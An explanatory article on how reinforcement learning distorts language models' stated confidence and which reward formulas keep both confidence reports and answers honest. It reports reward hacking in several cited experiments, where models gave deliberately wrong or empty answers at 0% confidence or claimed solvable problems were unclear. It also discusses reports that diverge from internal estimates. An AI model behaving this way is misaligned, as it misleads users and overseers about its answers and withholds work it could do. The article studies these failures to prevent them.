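# Keeping a model's reported uncertainty honest when the model is trained on it

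## Confidence reports and how optimisation can distort them

A confidence report, or uncertainty signal, is a number or statement that a language model gives with an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. People use these reports to decide which answers to check, which to discard and which questions to pass on to a person or a stronger model. Developers also use them in training, where they affect how much reward the model gets.

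Suppose a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened. It reasons for a few lines, answers 1869 and says it is 80% sure. A program compares the answer with a stored one and computes a reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence is subtracted. The right answer at 80% therefore gets 1 − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.96, while a wrong answer at 80% would have got 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. Training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely, including the stated 80% as well as the date.

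### Training terms

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it generates a response by drawing one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A reward is a number that scores a response. A gradient update then shifts the weights slightly to make tokens from high-reward responses more probable and tokens from low-reward responses less probable.

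Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code with tests. In its plain form, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to the same question. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

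The share of correct responses, here 0.75, is the group success rate, and it estimates the model's current chance of answering that question correctly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both use it to build the training target for the model's stated confidence. With eight samples the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the true chance is 0.75.

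*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. When the Suez answer is right and earns a positive advantage, the update reinforces both "1869" and "80%", regardless of how accurate the 80% estimate was.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Formally, if q is the reported confidence and a is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then E[a | q = v] = v for every value v that the model reports.

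Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help find the errors. A model that reports 52% on every right answer and 51% on every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its answers at 52% are always right and those at 51% are always wrong.

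Ten answers, too few to judge a real model, are enough to show how the usual measures work:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 too high | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 too high | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 too low | 0.58 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. In real data, reported confidence takes many values, so the evaluator has to choose how to group the answers. Damani and colleagues use ten groups.

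Positive calibration error (PCE) counts the same gap only where confidence exceeds accuracy, which leaves 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Ma and colleagues report it because ECE can fall during training merely because accuracy rises. A rise in accuracy can also lower PCE, so PCE doesn't fully solve this problem. By their printed formula, PCE can never exceed ECE, yet several of their PCE values are higher than the corresponding ECE values. They may have normalised the two differently, so comparing PCE values across papers is unwise without checking how each was normalised.

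The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For these ten answers it is 2.46 / 10 = 0.246. The one wrong answer reported at 0.9 contributes 0.81 of the 2.46, about a third. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of these pairs, counting ties as half, so AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

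Suppose the model had instead reported 0.6 for all ten answers. Six of them are right, so ECE would drop to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. Both are improvements, but AUROC would fall to 0.5, and a user would lose the only hint about which answers to distrust.

### Goodhart's law and three kinds of distortion

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring what it did before once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy to Keith Hoskin's rewording and to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the general effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it.

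In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails favour the strong form.

Training on confidence can distort two measures. The first is the model's stated number, which measures the answer's chance of being right. The second is the score the trainer computes from that number, such as the Brier term in the Suez example, which measures how good the number is.

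A distorted report is a confidence report that differs from the model's real chance of being right because training rewarded the difference. Suppose the reward for a right answer grows with the stated confidence, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right then does best to report 100%. The incentive to overstate can also be slight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards under which the true probability is still the best report, but a small overstatement loses less reward than an equal understatement. A model that cannot report the exact value then does better to err upwards.

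Pressure on the score can instead distort the answer, leading the model to give a worse answer because its confidence report will score better. If the reward is the Brier term alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right on its best attempt expects a penalty of 0.24. It can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they include abstentions when the grading marks them as wrong. Li and colleagues also warn of refusals and evasive answers. Calibration measures don't detect this problem, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% has a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. Calibration figures therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy.

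Spillover is a change in one part of a model's output caused by a reward applied only to another part. A model rewarded only for right answers may come to say 95% where it used to say 80%, even though no reward depended on the number. Since the report is not strictly a target here, the case is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation carries a system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Spillover and a distorted report can look identical in the measures, because both appear as a gap between confidence and accuracy. They need different remedies, because a better formula for scoring the report does not by itself remove the pressure from the reward for answers.

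### Four places to separate the report from the answer

A developer can protect the confidence report from optimisation pressure on the answer, and the answer from pressure on the report, by controlling four things: what the reward is based on, which tokens receive the training signal, which weights that signal updates, and which criteria people use for selection afterwards.

The reward formula determines which parts of the model's output affect the reward. The reward for the answer can ignore the model's stated confidence, while a separate reward compares that confidence with the outcome or the group success rate. A developer can also ask for a confession, a second output in which the model reports its failures and uncertainties and is rewarded only for honesty.

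Converting a reward into an update involves choosing which tokens the reward applies to. A segmented reward applies only to the tokens it concerns. Both Ma et al. and Li et al. compute one advantage for the answer and another for the confidence, and apply each to its own tokens.

With separate weights, something other than the answering network estimates the confidence. Damani and colleagues include two such arrangements in their comparisons. One is a second language model that learns to predict whether the first model's finished answers are right. The other is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as likely error from a model's internal activations.

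Selection happens after training, when people choose which version of a model to keep, which method to publish or which of several sampled answers to use. It needs no reward or gradient. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error, and that no choice of measure avoids this. If a team trains ten versions and keeps the one with the lowest ECE, that low score is probably partly luck, and it will make the model look better calibrated than it is. The same happens on a smaller scale when a user samples many answers and takes the one with the highest stated confidence, since answers with overstated confidence are more likely to be chosen. A trustworthy check therefore needs a held-out signal, a measurement that nobody uses to train the model or to select among its versions.

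Separating the answer from the confidence at one of these places does not separate them at the others. The reward in the Suez example has one term for the answer and one for the number, but the trainer adds them up, and standard GRPO then applies a single advantage to the whole response. Using separate advantages fixes that, but the weights are still shared. Fan and colleagues describe their two training signals, one for the text and one for the confidence value, as ones that "share parameters but no credit". An update meant for the confidence therefore still changes weights that also produce answers.

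The answer and the reported confidence are also linked through the text, because the model conditions whichever it writes second on the one it wrote first. Li and colleagues have the model state its confidence first, so a change in that number can change the answer, even if the two had separate weights.

Training can still distort the readings of a probe with separate weights, because it can change the model that the probe reads. If a developer trains a probe, freezes it and adds its reading to the model's reward, training will push the model towards activations that the probe scores as confident, whether or not the answers improve. If the developer leaves the probe out of the reward but uses it to choose which version to release, selection applies a weaker form of the same pressure.

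### Calibrated reports and honest reports

Calibration is how well a model's reported confidence matches outcomes, while honesty is how well it matches the model's own internal estimate of its chance of being right, to the extent it has one. Papers on confidence training often conflate the two. For instance, Tan and colleagues want rewards that encourage a model to be honest about its confidence, but they require the expected reward to be highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability of a right answer, which is a condition on calibration.

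A model can sincerely report a mistaken belief. If its training text repeats a common error, it may internally represent the affected answers as 90% likely and report 90% confidence when only 60% of them are right. This report is honest but badly calibrated, and optimisation hasn't distorted it, because nothing rewarded the departure from the truth. A high expected calibration error (ECE) on its own therefore doesn't show that optimisation has corrupted the model's confidence reports.

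Conversely, a model can have perfect calibration scores while misreporting its internal estimates. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 30% on the other half, but reports 60% on all of them. Its ECE is 0, the same as if it had reported the two estimates. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for honest reports, so a reward based on the Brier score favours honesty in this case.

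Outcomes tell us less about whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly than this example suggests. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that it is right is either 0 or 1, and that what remains is the subjective uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power. We can therefore check a report of 80% only by collecting many such reports and measuring how often the answers are right. Suppose we train the earlier model, which sincerely says 90% and is right 60% of the time, until it says 60%. It may have revised its internal estimate, or it may have kept the estimate and learned to state a lower number. It would get the same reward and the same score on every measure in the table in either case.

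## What ordinary training does to reported confidence

Training without safeguards for reported confidence usually uses plain RLVR, often combined with training on human preferences. Both can make a model overconfident, even when confidence isn't explicitly part of the reward.

### Guessing and concentration

Damani and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same as a mistake. Suppose a model has a one in eight chance of correctly guessing when a minor canal opened. A guess earns an average reward of 0.125, and "I don't know" earns 0. If one of eight sampled responses is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and gives each of the others about −0.38, including any that abstained. Training therefore makes guesses more common.

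Ma and colleagues argue that such a reward also forces the model to concentrate its probability on one response. If π(y|x) is the probability of the complete response y to question x, expected accuracy is the sum of π(y|x) over all the right responses. According to their mode-collapse proposition, any policy that maximises this sum gives probability 1 to a single right response, unless the objective includes a term that favours varied output. Their proof relies on the sum being linear in the probabilities. A linear function over probabilities that add up to 1 reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability.

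That proof doesn't fully prove the proposition, because the maximum need not lie only at a corner. If two responses are right, a policy that gives each one half the time has an expected accuracy of 1, the same as a policy that always gives the first. Any concentration on one of the right responses must therefore come from how training reaches the maximum, not from the reward.

A toy policy with one adjustable score per response shows how rewarding right responses can sharpen a model's distribution. Right response A has probability 0.4, right response B has 0.1 and a wrong response has 0.5, so expected accuracy J is 0.5. The gradient of J with respect to a response's score is π(y)(R(y) − J), where R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient is 0.2 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.25 for the wrong response. A's score rises four times as fast as B's because the model samples A four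 times as often, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows. This growth slows as J approaches 1, so the policy becomes sharper without necessarily collapsing onto one response.

A model that fully collapsed on a training question would be certain and right, so it wouldn't be overconfident. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also need the premise that a network's outputs change smoothly with the question while correctness can change abruptly. Near-certainty then carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong. The proposition also concerns the probability of whole responses, not the confidence stated in them, and a model could put all its probability on one response that ends with "I'm 60% sure".

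Training concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens much faster in some set-ups than in others. Researchers often track this by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is zero when one token has all of it. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026), a model trained with standard GRPO on mathematics problems lost most of its entropy within 20 training steps. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a small reasoning model on programming problems and saw a related measure fall only from 1.05 to 0.92 after 100 steps of GRPO.

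### Measured changes in confidence

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. The model was already overconfident before training. After training, its mean confidence had risen from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of its confidence had fallen from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence hardly varied from one answer to the next. The paper defines both stated and token-based confidence, but its description of this experiment doesn't specify which one these figures measure.

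Damani and colleagues provide a fuller comparison for stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain RLVR, once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on mathematics. They then tested each model on its own subject and on other datasets:

| Training data | Test data | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
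| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | Base | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
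| Mathematics | Five other datasets | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 while accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63%. If the model was overconfident at every level both before and after training, ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so its mean confidence rose from about 93% (0.397 + 0.53) to 100% (0.63 + 0.37). The gap narrowed because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points and confidence by only about 7. If accuracy had stayed at 39.7%, the trained model's reports would have produced an ECE of 0.60.

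The other measures fit this reading. A model that always reports 100% has a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers, here 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. On the six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In the mathematics run, ECE was likewise lower on mathematics and higher elsewhere.

The RLVR model gave no confidence numbers during this training. Damani and colleagues asked for them only at evaluation, so the change is a side effect of training on answers. Part of the change may come from how they asked. When they prompted the HotpotQA-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE fell to about the base model's level (0.39) on the six other datasets, but only to 0.34 on HotpotQA.

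After training, the model also still had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. The base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones even before training.

### Confidence on wrong answers

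A rise in mean confidence is harmful mainly when some of it comes from wrong answers. *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined right and wrong responses separately during training with a binary reward. It tracked entropy at "critical tokens", the 5–10% of positions where the model was relatively uncertain and where training had noticeably changed its predictions. Entropy started at about 1.6 for both groups but fell faster and further on wrong responses, so by late training the model was more certain at these tokens in wrong responses than in right ones.

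Chen and colleagues call this hallucinated certainty. The set of wrong responses changes as the model learns, so some of the difference could come from which questions the model still gets wrong. Token entropy is also not the same as stated confidence, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that different uncertainty measures don't necessarily rank outputs in the same order. Fan and colleagues found that the stated confidence of GRPO-trained models clusters on a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers.

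### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, training directly rewards overstatement.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer responses that report higher confidence. They took pairs of identical responses and appended a random confidence score to each copy, between 7 and 10 on one and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for responses that had been marked as the worse of their original pair, where high confidence was least appropriate.

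Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and an ordinary reward model. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model saw along with the answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ECE rose from 0.461 before PPO to 0.548 after. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model answered without writing out its reasoning and was right 10.5% of the time. Its ECE was 0.895 and its AUROC was 0.50, the values a model would get by claiming full confidence every time.

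PPO without the confidence requests lowered ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.425. Accuracy also rose, from 41.1% to 46.5%, so the lower ECE isn't evidence that the model reported confidence more cautiously. Another run kept the requests but used a reward model retrained to favor high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. ECE was 0.399, compared with 0.548 under the ordinary reward model, which is good evidence that the ordinary reward model caused the increase. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B, whose ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.177 with or without the requests.

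These experiments don't show how far human raters share the preference. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally lack explicit confidence scores. The preference could come from raters who liked confident wording, or from how a reward model extrapolates to scores absent from its training data.

### Rewarding the model's own certainty

Some methods use the model's certainty, rather than an answer key, as the reward. This directly targets any uncertainty signal that a developer reads from token probabilities. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduced one such method that rewards low entropy. It improved performance on five reasoning benchmarks, and confidence generally correlated with accuracy. The paper also warns that a model can be confidently wrong and that calibration errors can make the method fail catastrophically.

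He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why the same method can both help and fail. Their main derivation concerns a closely related reward, which gives 1 to responses that match the majority answer and 0 to the rest. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimised the reward at each round, the new probability would be

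p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, successive updates would raise the probability of a majority answer from 60% to about 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates move only part of the way each time. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, the model ends up always giving it. They extend the analysis to rewards based on entropy and other measures of certainty.

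In one experiment, a small model was trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases the model only became surer of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three its most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Rewarding certainty can therefore improve a model that is usually surer when it is right, because it makes the model give its most likely answers more often.

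Longer training tends to undo the gains. With the majority-vote reward, He and colleagues at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Training collapsed after around 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. Jin and colleagues compared four certainty rewards with GRPO on code. The best peaked at 16.6% accuracy at step 30, against 15.4% for GRPO at step 100, but accuracy with one of the four rewards later fell to 9.3%. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, because short responses scored as more certain. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), certainty rose while accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero in runs on two small models.

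Jin and colleagues also found that certainty had risen for both right and wrong programs after training, and that it distinguished them less well than in the GRPO-trained model. The damage was hard to reverse. After 50 steps of one certainty reward, 40 further steps of GRPO brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the level of GRPO from scratch. After 105 steps of that reward, the same 40 steps of GRPO brought it to only 12.0%.

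### A bias from GRPO's normalisation

The training algorithm can distort confidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied models that forecast chance events, where every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. They traced overconfidence to the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

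Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, half the group forecasts 80% and the other half 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.01 respectively. If it doesn't, they are −0.64 and −0.81. The 80% forecast does better on average, at −0.16 against −0.17. But dividing by the standard deviation turns each difference into advantages of +1 and −1, whatever its size. The 90% forecast then gets +1 four times out of five and −1 once, an average of +0.6, so training pushes the model towards forecasting 90%.

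Forecasts in their experiments stayed calibrated without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting models, omits the division for this reason. It also shows that the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how widely rewards vary under each outcome, so the distortion is not always overconfidence.

### Leaving confidence out of the reward

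If the model states its confidence after the answer and the reward depends only on the answer, basic policy-gradient training doesn't consistently push the stated confidence up or down. Individual updates reinforce whichever number accompanied a right answer, but these effects cancel over many samples. They cancel because, for a given answer y, the expected gradient of log π(q|y) over the model's own reports q is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by an advantage that doesn't depend on q. The effects may not cancel if the model states the number first, because the number can then influence the answer.

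Even when the pushes cancel, reported confidence can drift, because random fluctuations can accumulate and the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Tan and colleagues report a run in which the confidence of a 3-billion-parameter model settled at around 0.1 under a correctness-only reward and stayed there for hundreds of steps, although accuracy was improving. The same thing happened in runs with two rewards that did score confidence. In these runs, the model often expressed high confidence in its written analysis and then gave a score of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues could not reproduce the problem when they reran the training from the same starting point, and they attribute it to randomness and instability in the algorithm.

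Leaving the confidence report out of the reward removes one incentive to distort it, but the report can still become less accurate during training. A developer who relies on it has to check its accuracy again after training, even if the training never involved confidence.

Reported confidence may also be harder to repair later. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model samples. If all eight responses to a question report 100%, a calibration reward cannot favour a lower value. The paper therefore adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to teach the model to report low confidence on wrong responses without teaching it to imitate those responses.

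## Choosing a reward that keeps both the confidence and the answer honest

Ordinary training can make a model's reported confidence less accurate even when no reward depends on that confidence. A developer can respond by scoring the reported confidence and making that score part of the reward. The reward formula has to meet two conditions. The model should get the most reward by reporting its true chance of being right, and it should get the most reward by giving its best answer. Several standard scores meet the first condition but not the second.

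### The best report for a given answer

Suppose a model has settled on an answer that has probability p of being right, and it reports confidence q. Under a Brier penalty it loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right-hand side depends on q. That term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Overstating or understating it by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04, whatever p is. An absolute-error penalty, |a − q|, lacks this property. With p = 0.6, for example, the model would do best to report 100%.

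Under the Brier penalty, small errors in reported confidence reduce expected reward only slightly. A model that reports 65% when its true chance of being right is 60% loses 0.0025 in expected reward. Even an honest 60% report gets a penalty of 0.16 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, and this chance variation is so much larger than 0.0025 that training needs many samples to detect the error.

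### The best answer when the report is honest

The second term, −p(1 − p), remains even when the report is perfect. The model can change it by choosing a different answer, but not by reporting a different number. The term is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and lowest, at −0.25, when p is 0.5.

If the Brier penalty is the only reward, a model scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0, than by giving a sincere answer it is unsure of. A sincere answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24, and even one with a 95% chance has an expected reward of −0.05. The penalty also distorts the choice between two sincere guesses if both are unlikely to be right. The expected reward is −0.09 for a guess with a 10% chance of being right and −0.24 for one with a 40% chance, so the model scores better by choosing the guess that is less likely to be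 right.

Damani and colleagues tested this reward on a model that plain RLVR had already trained to answer HotpotQA questions. When they continued training with the Brier penalty alone, applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to 0%. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

Li and colleagues saw a similar failure in a model that states its confidence before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first for correct answers, then on the confidence reward alone. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while responses became much shorter. In one problem, the model had to find x given that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel. The answer is −2, but the model reported a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context. In another solvable problem, it had to evaluate a fraction in sin α and cos α given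 that tan α = 2. It reported a confidence of 0.005 and said the instruction was unclear.

The term p(1 − p) explains the first collapse better than the second. Li and colleagues compare the stated confidence with the group success rate, not with the outcome of a single answer. With eight independent responses in a group, the unavoidable part of the expected penalty falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/8, or 0.03 when p is 0.6. A sincere model that could predict its success rate exactly would therefore lose little. But a model can usually make only a rough estimate of its success rate on a new question. If it always declines, it can predict the rate exactly, because the rate is always zero. The reward may therefore favour declining because it makes the model's performance easier to predict.

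### Adding a reward for correctness

The reward in the Suez Canal example, which combines 1 for a right answer with the Brier penalty, is Damani and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With an honest report, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This expected reward rises as p goes from 0 to 1. An answer with p = 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36, one with p = 0.5 has 0.25, and a deliberately wrong answer still gets 0. Damani and colleagues state the result as a two-part theorem. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. Among answers whose confidence is reported this way, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

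Tan and colleagues derive rewards of this kind in another way, from a quiz with a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of (p − t)/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is above t.

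Suppose the model takes this quiz at every threshold, and its stated confidence determines where it answers. If it reports 60%, it answers at all thresholds below 0.6 and abstains at the rest. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the weighted total equals the RLCR reward. Overstating confidence makes the model answer at thresholds where its expected score is negative, and understating it makes the model abstain where its expected score is positive. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is equivalent to abstaining at every threshold, which scores 0. A sincere answer with an honest report has an expected total of at least 0, because the model answers only at thresholds where its expected score is positive.

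A reward with a single threshold gives much less information about confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". This model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, but the reward doesn't teach it to distinguish 55% from 95%. It was as accurate on HotpotQA as the RLCR model (62.1%), but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

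### Which scores and weights are safe

If the Brier penalty has weight w, the expected reward for an honest report is p − wp(1 − p). Its slope is 1 − w + 2wp, which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − w. The expected reward therefore rises with p throughout only if w is at most 1.

At w = 2, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. If the model's best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with an honest confidence of 30% has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% gets 0. For any w above 1, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward when the best p is below 1 − 1/w. That threshold is 0.2 for w = 1.25 and 0.8 for w = 5. A developer who raises the weight because calibration is improving too slowly can therefore give the model an incentive to answer hard questions wrong on purpose.

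Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can have the same effect. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and the true probability is again the best report. With a correctness reward of 1, an honest report then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is 0 at p = 0, falls to about −0.31 at p = 0.27 and returns to 0 only at about p = 0.65. If the best available answer has a lower chance of being correct than that, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward.

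To check a proper score for this flaw, the developer only needs to confirm that, when the reported confidence is close to 0%, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. Let f(q) be the total reward for a right answer reported at q, and g(q) the total reward for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Because q = p is the best report, a small change in the report has no first-order effect, so W changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). A more likely answer therefore has a higher expected reward as long as a right answer gets more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. Under a proper score, f never falls and g never rises as q increases, so the difference f(q) − g(q) is smallest near q = 0 and checking it there is enough.

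Under RLCR, a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when reported at 0% confidence, so the reward just meets the requirement that a right answer never earn less than a wrong one. If the Brier penalty is given a weight of w = 2, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. With the logarithmic score instead, a right answer reported at 0.1% earns about −5.9, and the loss grows without limit as the report approaches 0%. Under either of these alternatives, a model that has reported near-zero confidence earns more if its answer is wrong.

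Damani and colleagues state the same condition using a penalty S(q, a) and a correctness reward λ. The combined reward favours the most likely answer if and only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for all p. The last line of their printed derivative omits λ and has a sign error, but the condition is right. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough. Limiting reports to between 1% and 99% would cap the logarithmic difference at ln 99, so λ = 4.6 would then be enough.

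A penalty can be unbounded without causing trouble if it grows only for confident wrong answers, although Damani and colleagues describe the requirement as a bounded scoring rule. Tan and colleagues include such a reward, the Brier-log hybrid, in which an answer with reported confidence q earns q if it is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. This corresponds to giving every quiz threshold equal weight. A wrong answer reported at 99% earns about −3.6, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, but at 0% right and wrong answers both earn 0.

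The table compares expected rewards for honest reports. A negative value means the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence, which gets 0 under all five rewards.

| Reward | Expected reward with an honest report | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −p(1 − p) | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | p² | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
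| Correctness minus twice Brier | 2p² − p | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier-log hybrid | p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

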